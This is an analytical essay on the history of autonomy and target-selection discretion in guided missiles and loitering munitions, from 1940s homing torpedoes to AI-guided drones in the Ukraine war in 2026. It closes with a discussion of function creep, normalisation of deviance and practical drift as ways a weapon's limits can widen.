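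Missiles that home on radar signals can hit friendly forces, because a signal does not necessarily show whose radar sent it. In April 1972, two Shrikes from American aircraft hit the American warship Worden off Vietnam and killed a sailor. On 24 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American F-16 fired a HARM at an American Patriot air-defence battery near Najaf, damaging its radar without hurting anyone. The pilot believed that a hostile missile site was tracking the aircraft. He also had some reason to fear Patriots, since one had shot down a British Tornado the day before, killing both crew members.

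The 2003 case, sometimes cited against autonomous weapons, is poor evidence of target reselection because the missile hit the radar the pilot chose. A person had misidentified a friendly signal as hostile. It is less clear whether the aircrews in 1972 chose Worden's radar themselves or whether their missiles turned to it after launch.

A closer example of the problem of discretion is a HARM that flew into Bulgaria in 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, and hit a house on the edge of Sofia without killing anyone. NATO said an aircraft had fired it in self-defence at a Yugoslav radar. Later American upgrades added satellite navigation, partly so that crews could keep the missile away from areas with friendly or civilian emitters. Such an area limit constrains a missile even when its seeker has locked onto the wrong signal.

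### Anti-armour weapons and Brimstone's laser

Work uses the Sensor Fuzed Weapon, a bomb with forty submunitions, to defend approving a whole group of targets. Its novelty was the number of choices that followed a single release. The search lasts a few seconds and is limited to an area that Work says is ideally 1,500 by 500 feet, or about 17 acres. The United States deployed the weapon in 1999 and used it in Iraq in 2003.

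Work also describes a plan to put six searching anti-armour submunitions on an Army missile with a range of 190 miles. The Army never fielded that combination. Vehicles have more time to move during such a long flight, so the group that an officer approved might have left or dispersed before the submunitions arrived. Textron stopped making the Sensor Fuzed Weapon after announcing the decision in 2016. The controversy at the time was about cluster munitions and the unexploded remains they leave, with little attention to which vehicle each submunition selected.

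Brimstone, a British missile, went further than the Sensor Fuzed Weapon because it could search a larger area for armoured vehicles on its own. It entered Royal Air Force service in 2005 with a radar seeker. A crew could fire it towards an area that held enemy armour without picking out each vehicle, and the missile would start searching for armoured vehicles only once it got there. Its designers expected it to be used against columns of Soviet tanks, where it would find many legitimate targets and few civilian vehicles.

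By the time Brimstone was ready, Britain was fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan, among civilians and against people who drove ordinary vehicles. The rules of engagement required a person to identify the target, and the radar version could not meet that requirement. In 2008 the RAF therefore introduced a version that had a laser mode as well as radar. An operator holds a laser on the chosen vehicle until the missile hits it and can move the spot away at the last moment. The operator can therefore choose the target and, in effect, recall the missile, but someone must remain in a position to see the target.

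Dual Mode Brimstone kept its radar seeker, so the missile's discretion was withdrawn only through a different setting and a rule about when to use it. A limit that exists only in the rules of engagement can be lifted temporarily. In September 2011, RAF aircraft fired about two dozen Brimstones in a salvo at armoured vehicles in the Libyan desert, reportedly in the original radar mode. The conditions there again resembled those the missile's designers had imagined.

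The Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System, or LOCAAS, was a small American weapon that could fly 70 miles and then search 62 square miles for anything that matched its target library, or a larger area if it had used less fuel on the way. Work says that developers wanted it to hunt the mobile missile launchers that had been so hard to find in the 1991 Gulf War, while Scharre and Horowitz say its targets were tanks. Both accounts agree that the United States never deployed it, and it never got as far as having rules of engagement.

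According to Work, Pentagon leaders feared that LOCAAS would hit the wrong things, especially in longer or wider searches. A data link would have let an operator check each target, but they did not add one because of its cost and vulnerability. If Work is right, this is the clearest case in the history of these weapons of officials refusing a degree of discretion because of the risk.

His account deserves some caution. Work was arguing that the Pentagon, where he had been a senior official, can be trusted with autonomous weapons, and LOCAAS is the only cancelled weapon he cites as evidence. He also explains the cancellation by quoting a directive from 2012, although LOCAAS was a project of the 1990s and early 2000s. The worry he describes is plausible and fits what happened to TASM, but weapons programmes are also cancelled for lack of money or because no service will sponsor them, and he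 discusses neither possibility.

### LRASM and the return of the anti-ship Tomahawk

The Long-Range Anti-Ship Missile (LRASM) offers much of what Navy officials told auditors in the 1990s that they wanted. A crew gives it a target and an area, and the missile compares what it finds there with stored information about ships. It is therefore limited to that area and to a much narrower target profile than TASM's. Filipoff notes that the first aircraft to carry it was the B-1, an Air Force bomber.

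19FortyFive, a defence website, describes a Super Hornet firing an LRASM at the Tarawa, a retired US assault ship, during a multinational exercise. The missile flew low over open ocean in a preset direction, then used its own sensors to detect, classify and home in on the ship, with no outside guidance. This is good evidence that the missile can find a ship, but much weaker evidence about whether it can avoid attacking the wrong one, because the exercise took place in cleared water against an undefended hulk.

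Gubrud, who objects to LRASM's semi-autonomous label, and the officials who gave it that label are arguing about the same feature, the missile's better recognition. This makes LRASM less likely than TASM to hit a neutral ship. It also makes up for old information, so a long search without contact becomes acceptable again. An improvement in safety can therefore lead to more discretion, and a person who looked only at error rates would miss the added discretion.

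The anti-ship Tomahawk has also returned. DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office, describes a modernisation of the missile that supports a new version, the Maritime Strike Tomahawk. According to The War Zone, Tomahawks in service can already engage moving ships, and a variant better suited to the task is to follow. With a redirection link, the new missile need not repeat TASM's arrangement, but it is unclear from public descriptions what the seeker may do if the link fails.

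### Golden Horde and the playbook

The weapons described so far choose targets alone, but in Golden Horde, a US Air Force research programme, bombs exchanged information in flight and divided targets among themselves. Before take-off, people loaded the targets, their order of priority, the rules of engagement and a "playbook" of permitted responses to events. On the way down, the bombs could still change which of them would attack each target.

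In the first test, in December 2020, an F-16 released two bombs, which detected a jammer interfering with satellite navigation. The preloaded rules ranked the jammer below two other targets, so the bombs assigned themselves to those targets. But technicians had loaded the wrong software, so the new instructions never reached the navigation systems. Instead of hitting the targets, both bombs flew to a fail-safe location that planners had chosen for such an event.

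That test is usually, and fairly, counted as a partial success. The fail-safe is a good example of a limit that works without communication or a correct decision by the weapon. The Air Force then tested four bombs in February 2021 and six that May. In the May test, a ground station also sent a new target to bombs already in the air. The Air Force later moved the work into simulation and did not put the bombs into service.

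The American definitions allow bombs to swap targets within a selected group, as long as people have put every target on the list. The jammer is a harder case because the bombs detected it in flight. They left it alone because somebody had ranked it third. If planners had ranked "any jammer" first, the same bombs could have attacked an object whose position nobody knew at launch, which amounts to a class search. The difference would be one entry in a file that planners can rewrite before each flight, so someone reviewing the bomb's design might not see it.

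### What the surveys count

Heather Roff, a political scientist, tried to establish systematically how much autonomy deployed weapons already had. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons, Artificial Intelligence and Meaningful Human Control* (Roff and Moyes, 2017) describes a set of 256 systems, of which 31 percent were American, 27 percent Russian, and 5 percent each Chinese, German and French. The set had grown to 284 systems when the Future of Life Institute wrote about it. Roff checked each system for about 20 capacities, such as navigation, homing, target identification and firing.

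A yes-or-no record of this kind can show how common homing is, but not how much discretion a homing weapon is given. Nearly every weapon in the table below would be recorded as "yes".

| Weapon | What people fixed | What the weapon chose | Main bounds | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wren, 1943 | Direction and moment of firing | A source of propeller noise | Straight run, short reach | Torpedo steers itself |
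| Fido, 1943 | Place of the drop | An underwater noise | Short reach | Weapon follows a submarine that moves |
| Exocet and Harpoon, 1970s | Expected position of a ship | A radar echo | Small search area, short flight | Crew may never see the target |
| TASM, 1980s | Bearing and estimated range | A ship found by searching | Search area, fuel | Missile hunts if the ship has moved |
| HARM, 1980s | A radar, or a likely site | In one mode, the emitter | Radar type, direction, minutes of flight | Wider range of radars than Shrike |
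| Sensor Fuzed Weapon, 1999 | A group of vehicles | Individual vehicles | Seconds, about 17 acres | One release, many choices |
| Brimstone, 2005 | An area with enemy armour | A matching vehicle | Area, target class | Missile searches for its vehicle |
| Brimstone in laser mode, 2008 | One vehicle, until impact | Nothing | Operator's laser | Selection returns to a person |
| LRASM, 2018 | A target and an area | A ship that matches | Area, narrow profile | Recognition replaces fresh information |
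| Golden Horde tests, 2020–21 | Targets, priorities, rules | Which bomb attacks what | Target list, fail-safe location | Bombs reallocate targets together |

Roff's data also leave out the withdrawals, because they cover weapons that were in service when she compiled them. TASM had been withdrawn by then, and LOCAAS never entered service. SIPRI's *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017) has the same limitation, since it sorts existing systems into air defences, vehicle protection systems, robotic sentries, guided munitions and loitering weapons. Both are useful surveys of a single moment, but a reader who treated them as histories would see only the weapons that survived and would think discretion had grown more steadily than it did.

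Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, published a later survey, *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2022). It argues that earlier weapons of this kind were mostly defensive, often fixed in place beside their operators, and had set target profiles, while newer ones cover larger areas for longer and may have more complex or changeable profiles. For homing weapons, the claims about defensive use and smaller areas are doubtful. Torpedoes and anti-ship missiles were offensive from the start, and TASM was searching large areas of ocean forty years before the survey appeared. The claim about changeable profiles is stronger, since a Wren's designers settled what it would home on when they built it, whereas the planners of a Golden Horde flight could revise their bombs' priorities before every take-off.

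## Loitering munitions: from waiting for radars to searching for targets

Golden Horde's bombs spent only minutes in the air, and little changes on the ground in that time. A loitering munition can stay up for hours, so the people who launched it know less and less about what is beneath it.

### What arrives during the wait

In the shipping example, the crew's report was already old when the missile switched on its radar. Waiting creates a separate problem, because a crew might know every vehicle on a stretch of road at launch but nothing about those that will arrive over the next few hours.

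Suppose a weapon watches that road for an enemy vehicle. Six other vehicles arrive each hour, and the recognition software mistakes one in 50 of them for the target. The flight times below are those of real weapons, although none of them searches for vehicles in exactly this way.

| Time in the air | Weapon with that flight time | Other vehicles that arrive | Chance that at least one passes as a match |
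|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 minutes | HARM | 0.45 | 1 percent |
| 15 minutes | Switchblade 300 | 1.5 | 3 percent |
| 2.5 hours | Harpy, according to Brookings | 15 | 26 percent |
| 9 hours | Harpy, according to its maker | 54 | 66 percent |

These figures are rough. The search ends early if the enemy vehicle turns up, which lowers the later percentages. Software that accepts one farm lorry will probably also accept the next lorry of the same model, so the errors would cluster. But the recognition software is equally good in every row, and only the waiting time differs. Bode and Watts make the general point, without calculations, that as sensor-guided weapons fly farther and stay up longer, it becomes harder to predict where, when and whom they will strike.

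The table also assumes that software recognises the target. If an operator watches the weapon's video instead, a long flight gives them more time to look for civilians, check other reports or wait for a bus to pass. Longer endurance can therefore widen the weapon's discretion or improve the operator's judgement, depending on which of them identifies the target. Designers have tried both arrangements, starting with weapons that identified targets themselves.

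### Weapons that waited for radars

Radar crews had learned to switch off their radars when they saw an anti-radiation missile coming. A missile with a few minutes of fuel could then only fly towards the signal's last location. A weapon that circled overhead could wait for the crew to switch the radar on again, and if the crew kept the radar off out of fear, it was no threat to aircraft.

The US Air Force and Navy began work on such a weapon, Tacit Rainbow, in the early 1980s. It was a small jet-powered missile that would fly to an area chosen before launch, circle there and attack a radar that matched its stored list. If the radar stopped transmitting during the attack, the missile could resume circling. The Pentagon cancelled it in 1991 after delays and rising costs, and it was never used in combat.

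Harpy, which Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) also began developing in the 1980s, did enter service. *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue* (Watts and Bode, 2023) lists Israel, China, India, South Korea and Turkey as its users. Harpy had wide discretion even by later standards. This was tolerable because it targeted air-defence radars, which broadcast a fairly distinctive signal, and few civilian objects produce anything like it. The road in the table is much harder to search.

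A weapon that can return to waiting after starting an attack can also change targets. Chien Hsiang, a Taiwanese weapon that analysts call a near-copy of Harpy, can reportedly abandon an attack when the radar switches off and resume circling. Officials at its developer say it can fly more than 500 kilometres further in case the signal returns. It is unclear from public descriptions whether it would wait for the same radar or attack another of the same type, and perhaps the seeker can't distinguish between them.

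IAI was more explicit about a later version, Harpy NG, which it showed in 2016. According to Watts and Bode, planners can program it to attack a secondary target, or to ditch in a designated area, if it cannot find the target its operator designated. This deliberate target reselection resembles the stored alternatives in a Block IV Tomahawk, except that nobody has to send a message to trigger the change. The weapon has more choice if planners can enter a type of radar as the secondary target instead of one particular radar site, but the catalogue gives no detail on that.

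Harpy NG also flies for longer and detects a wider range of frequencies than the original, because air defences had become more advanced. The nine hours that IAI now advertises for Harpy may describe this version. If so, the weapon now sold as Harpy can search for more than three times as long as the one in Brookings' comparison, and for a broader class of radars, while its official purpose remains the same.

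### An operator with a camera

A weapon that homes on signals cannot attack something that doesn't transmit. IAI's next loitering munition, Harop, developed in the 2000s, therefore also carried a camera. Over a two-way link, an operator could watch the video, pick a target and call off the attack. Harop could attack missile launchers, vehicles and buildings, a far broader class of targets than Harpy's, but a person now chose the individual target. Image recognition was poor at the time, so the designers probably had little alternative.

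Switchblade 300, which American troops took to Afghanistan in about 2012, used the same arrangement in a tube-launched weapon that a soldier could carry. The operator sees the target until almost the last moment and can call off the strike if a civilian appears. A mortar, the usual alternative for soldiers under fire from an enemy behind a wall, fires rounds that can't be called off. Switchblade thus gave its users more control than Harpy did, and more than the older weapons it partly replaced.

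Over roughly twenty years, the typical loitering munition went from choosing its own target to attacking one that an operator had picked on a screen. IAI even developed a data link for Harpy so that people could designate targets remotely. Engagement discretion shrank during this period while sales grew, so the trend from Harpy to the drones of 2026 was not steady.

The older arrangement did not disappear. Mini Harpy, which IAI unveiled in 2019, combines it with the newer one. It can reportedly carry out an entire attack on a radar by itself, but an operator uses its camera to guide it against anything that isn't transmitting. An IAI executive said the company designed it for targets that "blink" for a few seconds at a time, which leaves an operator little time to respond. Its designers gave the weapon discretion where the signal was distinctive and time was short, and kept a person in charge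 where identifying the target meant interpreting a picture.

### What Bode and Watts could and could not count

Bode and Watts looked for a pattern across loitering munitions by cataloguing 24 of them, which at least 16 states have acquired. Their report also includes case studies of the wars in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine. For each weapon, they recorded the range, endurance, sensors, target type, users and development history, along with whatever public information they found about autonomous flight, autonomous attack and human control. Their sources were makers' brochures, defence ministry statements, news reports, earlier catalogues and social media.

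They sorted the weapons by main target. Three attack radars, eight attack armoured vehicles and thirteen attack people. Most of the 24 therefore belong to a group that hardly existed when Harpy was new. The proportions show how far the idea had spread from its original purpose, but not what armies hold, because the 24 were chosen to represent a range of countries and well-known systems.

Makers advertise most of these weapons as having a human in the loop, an operator who approves each strike, watches by video and can abort. Bode and Watts accept that such weapons do not fit neatly into the category of autonomous weapons, but conclude that automation has already reduced the quality of people's control over particular attacks and that it may be "more nominal than meaningful". They worry especially about strikes on people and in populated areas. They recommend a binding treaty that would keep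 direct human assessment of each target, limit the area and duration of searches, and ban the use of machine learning in targeting.

The catalogue has limits as evidence for that conclusion, as Watts and Bode acknowledge. They had not used the weapons or watched tests, and they call their entries more indicative than definite. Public statements about autonomy were vague and sometimes contradictory. Watts and Bode also did not know the rules of engagement, so a weapon might have an automatic mode that no army has ever used. This uncertainty applies even to Harpy, which its maker calls "fully autonomous". Bode and Watts say it remains unclear whether anyone has fielded such a weapon in an autonomous mode.

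Brochures can also overstate or understate a weapon's autonomy. A company may exaggerate its software's abilities to impress an air force, then stress the operator's role when journalists ask about killer robots. The researchers found references to artificial intelligence for only two of the 24, Lancet-3 and Kargu-2, which suggests that in early 2023 most makers either had little AI to advertise or chose not to advertise it.

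The catalogue is strong evidence that designers were adding automatic functions to more weapons, for use against more kinds of target, but weaker evidence that control had got worse, because that depends on what the weapons are compared with. A Switchblade operator who relies on a small, shaky video feed may understand the scene less well than a soldier standing in it, but much better than a gunner several kilometres away or the crew that launched a Harpy. Bode and Watts say that gaps in public data fundamentally limit what anyone can know about the precise quality of control. Their concern that an operator's approval can become a formality is reasonable, but testing it would require studying operators at work.

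### Kargu-2 in Libya

The best-known claim that a loitering munition hunted people by itself comes from Libya. In March 2020, forces loyal to the government in Tripoli, with Turkish support, counter-attacked the troops of Khalifa Haftar, a rival commander. A year later, the UN Panel of Experts on Libya, which monitored the arms embargo, reported to the Security Council that combat drones and "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down and remotely engaged Haftar's supply convoys and retreating soldiers. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter with an explosive charge. The Panel wrote that the autonomous weapons could attack without a data connection to an operator, and called this "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability".

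The Panel did not say that a drone had killed somebody without a human order, though many newspapers read the passage that way. Its sentence covers several kinds of aircraft, so a reader cannot tell what, if anything, a Kargu-2 hit, and it does not attribute any particular death to a Kargu-2. The statement that the weapon could attack without a link to an operator describes its programming, and the word "remotely" could just as well suggest a pilot at a screen. The Panel published no flight log, video or software that would show which mode the operators used.

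STM, the manufacturer, denied the story. Its chief executive said in 2021 that the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button. The company had an obvious interest in saying so, but its advertising for the drone's image processing and machine learning is not good evidence of autonomous attack, since the same features could help an operator follow a moving target.

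Settling the matter would require evidence that the Kargu-2s in Libya had a mode for finding their own targets, that their users switched it on, and that one of them then struck something. The Panel's description gives some support to the first point, but no public evidence establishes the other two. The case is still useful, mostly because it shows how little an outsider can learn about a weapon's discretion from knowing that the weapon was present.

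### When the link fails

The war in Ukraine made this question much more urgent, because both armies depend on small drones that pilots fly by video, and both jam each other's radio links. According to CSIS, drones carry out roughly 80 percent of strike missions on each side, and most are lost when the link fails because they fall or drift off course. A strike by one small drone can also occupy three to six people, including a pilot, a sensor operator, an engineer and a commander, and the pilots have become prime targets. Armies therefore have reasons to do without the link even when it works.

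A weapon that loses its link can do one of four things, and these leave very different amounts of the decision to its software.

| Response | Who selected what it hits | Evidence of use by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Abort | Nobody, because there is no attack | Crashes are common, but they are mostly plain failures; some makers offer a planned abort |
| Continue to the last chosen target | The operator | Large-scale use by Russia and Ukraine |
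| Find that target again after losing sight of it | The operator, if the software matches the right object | Makers describe the ability; reports from the war rarely distinguish it from continuing |
| Take another target | The software | No confirmed case in which jamming triggered the switch |

American policy calls for the weapon to break off or refer the decision to a person. Harpy NG has a built-in option to abort by ditching in a set area, though the public record doesn't show anyone using it in combat.

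Continuing to the chosen target is by far the best documented of the four. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* traces Russia's use of machine vision, software that follows an object in a camera image, to the Lancet-3, a Russian loitering munition. The Lancet began much like Switchblade, with an operator choosing targets by video. From mid to late 2023, a version with machine vision could keep homing after a jammer cut the link. The report adds that drones of this kind still relied on people to distinguish targets.

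Ukraine has the same ability. In August 2026 an analyst from a Ukrainian drone regiment told 24 Канал that drones were increasingly able to finish an attack after jamming cut their connection (*Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок*, 2026). Drone crews often call this the "last mile". A pilot flies the drone close enough to see a vehicle and marks it on the screen, and the software steers the rest of the way.

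This kind of terminal guidance adds very little to what the weapon can choose, but if the link is gone, the pilot can't call off the attack when a child climbs out of the vehicle. Without the software, the drone would have crashed harmlessly, or at least somewhere else. The software therefore turns failed attacks into completed ones against targets that a person selected, but without the final check by the pilot that had made Switchblade better than a mortar.

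When a drone seems to have found a lost target again, it may have picked up a similar vehicle instead, as with the car under the bridge. An outside observer would see the drone keep going in either case, so it is hard to say how often the behavior in the third row of the table has already become the behavior in the fourth.

Jamming has also pushed designers to build drones with no radio link at all. This leaves no link for a jammer to disrupt, but it also means no operator can pick a target near the end of the flight. Planners must therefore either give the drone exact coordinates or let its software choose.

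### Finding out what V2U does

By mid-2026, CSIS judged that nobody had fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy", which would require a drone to take a goal, plan its own route, navigate without satellites, find and identify the target, and choose how to strike it. CSIS thought that Russia had come closest with V2U, a strike drone that it calls fully autonomous. CSIS also found that narrower functions, such as target recognition and help with navigation, were already routine in Ukraine.

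The same CSIS paper also says that Russia "is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine". Both statements can be true if the second refers to drones that pick their own targets but do not meet every item on the list. The American definition of an autonomous weapon is less demanding, and a drone that picks its own targets along a route drawn by a person would meet it. CSIS does not explain how the two statements fit together, and reading only one would give the wrong idea of its findings.

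Sources also disagree about V2U. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Reportedly Shoots Down Russia's New AI-Powered Shahed-136 Drone* quotes a Ukrainian source who says that V2U uses machine vision for terminal targeting, like a self-guiding warhead, which would make it much more like Lancet. There is similar doubt about a modified Shahed, a long-range one-way attack drone of Iranian design. In Tom's Hardware's *Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin*, a Ukrainian general calls this version a "digital predator" that identifies targets without coordinates.

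Wreckage alone cannot resolve these disputes. Investigators keep finding the Jetson Orin, a small computer sold commercially for a few hundred dollars, which hobbyists and companies use in robots. Ukrainian intelligence reported one in a new Russian cruise missile, the S-71M Monokhrom, in August 2026. But a weapon could use a camera and a computer to recognise landmarks, to follow a target that somebody marked, or to search for one. The difference is in the software, which investigators seldom recover in readable form.

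### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, a Russian Molniya, a cheap drone that looks like a model aeroplane, exploded beside a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. According to Ukrainian officials and drone experts cited in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026), operators had programmed the drone to fly to the station, where its software was to choose the exact target, most likely a propane tank.

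Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026) reports that the drones in the attack carried cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. The one that killed the three people was flying in a group of about six, none of which transmitted signals. The drones contained Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers. The computer from the Zaporizhzhia strike was unencrypted, so experts could examine the terrain images that kept the drone on course and code that, they said, showed which kinds of object it had learned to recognise and attack.

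This is far better evidence than anything public about Kargu-2, but it still comes from one side in a war. New York Times reporters photographed the computers in two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed what they were, but the published material doesn't include the wreckage of the drone that caused the deaths. Independent experts have not published an analysis of the code. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called the strike the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with a self-targeting system, while describing the Nvidia module as the best proof that Russia was experimenting with such a system.

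The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that the drone failed to get round a building near the petrol station and blew up there. By this account the drone failed at steering, and nothing suggests that its software mistook a student for a propane tank. Before launch, people had made the choice that put civilians in danger, which was to attack a working petrol station in a city. Headlines such as Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) make it easy to misread what went wrong.

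The drone's discretion may have been quite narrow. If it could attack only the tanks at one named station, the operator had arguably selected a small, discrete group, and the American definitions might allow the label "semi-autonomous". If it would have attacked any propane tank along the last stretch of its flight, it was searching for a class. The published accounts do not say which was the case, or how far from the station the software began searching. Either way, the permission covered a smaller area and a shorter time than Harpy's users could allow in the 1980s. More important differences are that the target was an ordinary civilian object and the setting was a city street.

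Kramer reports a reasonable argument for such software. Some experts think future weapons should be required to have AI, because a weapon that examines its target before striking may be safer than an unguided shell. In principle, the Molniya had a better chance of hitting the intended object than a drone that flies blindly to coordinates. But an expert at Kharkiv's aviation institute said that the Molniya's developers had trained it in virtual reality. Simulator images would be a poor guide to what else the software might accept as a target on a real street, much as testing a weapon only on warships shows little about whether it would also attack liners.

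How widely Russia uses these drones is uncertain. Three days before the fatal strike, the Ukrainian radio specialist known as "Flash" said that Russia had begun using the autonomous Molniya en masse in Zaporizhzhia (Костенко, 2026, *Росія масово використовує автономні дрони "Молния" зі штучним інтелектом у Запоріжжі*). Kramer and Meduza describe experiments and tests, which Ukraine says began in May. The two descriptions may differ more in tone than in substance, since the drones came in repeated waves and an army can test a cheap drone by launching large numbers of them at a city.

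### Ukraine's own tests

Ukraine has also tried self-targeting drones, although the accounts vary a lot in quality. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) discusses a report that surfaced in June 2026 about a test near Chasiv Yar two years earlier. Ten drones supposedly cut their own communications, searched for Russian soldiers in what their developers called "Terminator mode", and killed some of them. If the report is true, the test predates Zaporizhzhia and gave the drones much wider discretion, because the target class was people.

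The claim comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer with products to sell, and the government in Kyiv has not confirmed it. Small Wars Journal notes that a drone without a data link may leave no operator's log or video, which makes such claims hard to check. Zaporizhzhia was an exception because the Russians had apparently left the computer unencrypted.

A statement by Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's defence minister until the summer of 2026, carries more weight. In June he told an interviewer that the next step was cheap drones that would search for targets and destroy them, according to dev.ua's *The next stage of war will be associated with AI*. After losing his post, he said in another interview, *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says*, that Ukraine had tested, in strikes on Russian-occupied Crimea, a drone that chooses targets with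 no radio connection to a pilot. According to that interview, the drone had not gone into mass production. Nobody has reported deaths from those strikes.

Officially, Ukraine does not field weapons that select and engage targets without a person. Fedorov's account fits that position only if a strike on a real enemy can count as a test. Small Wars Journal also says that Ukraine prohibits AI in the final stage of interception, which is hard to reconcile with the last-mile guidance that Ukrainian units describe openly. Perhaps the rule covers the decision to attack and not the steering. Ukrainian soldiers were still saying in October 2026 that people make that decision, according to Radio Europa Liberă's *Ucraina testează drone bazate pe IA* (2026), a report on drones that can find, follow and destroy a target.

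### December 2026

Most of the AI drones the two armies used in 2026 still attacked targets a person had picked. Earlier that year, The New York Times' *Enter the killer robots* had described AI in Ukrainian weapons as in its infancy and most helpful in recognising targets. By October, LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026) was reporting growing use of AI-guided drones, asking whether jamming would lose its effect, and considering decoys. Defenders who can no longer cut a drone's link to its operator can try to present a false target, as Allied escorts did with noisemakers in 1943, and a drone that turns away from a decoy will need something else to attack.

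Some newer claims concern larger weapons, such as Russian long-range drones and cruise missiles. Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* (2026) states as fact that Russia uses weapons that navigate without satellites, lock on to targets automatically and keep homing after losing contact with an operator. But it relies on reports from Ukrainian intelligence for the claim that drones and cruise missiles search for and choose their own targets. It also notes that Tomahawk missiles were already navigating by camera in the 1980s, comparing the ground with stored images.

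In the most recent case, Russian forces struck Kyiv on 2 December with drones that use autonomous guidance, according to Kryzhanivska (2026) in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, a weekly survey published three days later. She writes that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator, but does not say that the drones over Kyiv did so. They may only have navigated on their own to places that planners had chosen. Russia had also begun sending dozens of jet-powered drones in daylight, although they do better at night. Analysts she cites think the purpose is to train and calibrate autonomous systems for later attacks.

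## Does the record show drift?

If Russia is flying drones over Kyiv in daylight to calibrate autonomous weapons for later attacks, it is widening their discretion on purpose. Small steps amount to drift only if nobody reviews or approves their sum, so finding drift means looking at what people approved as well as at what the weapons can do.

A planned upgrade can change a weapon as much as drift can. It counts as planned because someone set out the whole change beforehand and someone else could have refused it. For example, the US Navy was considering a redirection link for Tomahawk in the mid-1990s, and the missile that entered the fleet in 2004 had one.

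### Four related ideas

Function creep is the expansion of a technology beyond its original purpose. The European Union set up Eurodac, a database of asylum seekers' fingerprints, to work out which country should handle an asylum application. In 2012 the European Commission proposed letting police search it in terrorism investigations. *The concept of function creep* (Koops, 2021) defines the term as a change in a data-processing system's proper activity that transforms the system without people noticing, and is therefore open to dispute. The change can look like a simple extension even though it is a change in kind. Under the Eurodac proposal, police would search the same fingerprints, but the asylum seekers would become possible suspects. A critique from the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, argues that people are wrong to treat function creep as an exception, because the possibility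 of adding functions is a core feature of these systems.

A weapon's purpose and its discretion can change independently. Harop gained a new purpose because its camera let it attack buildings as well as radars, but an operator now chose the target. Only Harpy NG is a candidate for drift, because it kept Harpy's purpose but searched for longer.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced the term "normalization of deviance" in a 1996 book on the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints in the shuttle's booster rockets. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, engineers kept applying fixes to the O-ring problem and the shuttle kept coming back, so NASA came to regard the problem as an acceptable risk. Hours before the January 1986 launch, engineers at the boosters' manufacturer advised against flying below 53°F, but their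 managers overruled them. The shuttle launched at 36°F, and all seven crew members died.

Vaughan had expected to find managers breaking rules, but she told Times Higher Education that the supposed violations were "completely consistent with NASA rules". Each time the seals had a problem, officials acknowledged the danger, reviewed the evidence and formally accepted the risk. But they compared each problem with what they had accepted the time before, so a standard that was conservative in 1977 had become very risky by 1986 without the organisation realising it. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *History As Cause* (2003) found the same process behind the loss of a second shuttle. Falling foam had damaged that shuttle, and foam may have come off on every earlier mission.

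Practical drift can happen without any official act. On 14 April 1994, two American F-15 fighters shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. Investigators spent almost two years on the case and found no culprit. Snook, in *Friendly Fire*, attributes the deaths to practical drift, which he describes as "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". Leveson, Allen and Storey, in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident*, examine the shootdown as a failure of control at each level of the organisation.

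In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen (1997) tries to explain why such movement tends to go one way. He pictures people at work as moving inside a space with three limits: bankruptcy, an unbearable workload and the limit of safe operation. Managers push away from bankruptcy and workers away from overload, so everyday improvisation moves the organisation towards the safety limit. One of his cases is the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge, Belgium, in 1987. People responsible for cargo, passenger numbers, timetables and berths had each tried to save time or money, and none of them could see how their decisions combined. He adds that when a system has several defences, losing one usually has no visible effect.

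Vaughan could test her idea because NASA's papers were in the National Archives. The equivalent papers for most weapons are secret, and so are most rules of engagement. That makes practical drift, the gap between a rule and what crews actually do, especially hard for an outsider to detect.

### How a limit moves

A weapon's effective limit is the set of targets it may attack in the conditions where people use it. This limit can change in four ways, only one of which requires a formal decision.

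**Authority is formally widened.** When the US Navy accepted TASM, a missile that searched for its target ship, it was clear who made the decision and when, even though, as GAO complained, nobody had officially approved the mission need.

**Operators switch on a dormant capability.** The RAF reportedly did this in 2011 when it fired Brimstones in their original radar mode over the Libyan desert. Bode and Watts worry about operators doing this with loitering munitions, because many that are advertised as having a human in the loop appear technically able to attack without one. Watts reports in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, submitted to a British parliamentary inquiry, that officials at Switchblade's manufacturer have said the technology for a fully autonomous mission "pretty much exists today". Bode (2025) notes in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI* that STM advertised "both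 autonomous and manual modes" for the Kargu-2 before it began insisting that an operator performs every mission.

Bode warns that armies with such a capability may eventually use it. That is plausible, because using an existing mode requires no new budget and perhaps no new approval. But an unused mode shows only that armies could use it. The laser-guided Brimstones that the RAF introduced in 2008 kept their radar mode, but the rules in Afghanistan still required a person to identify the target.

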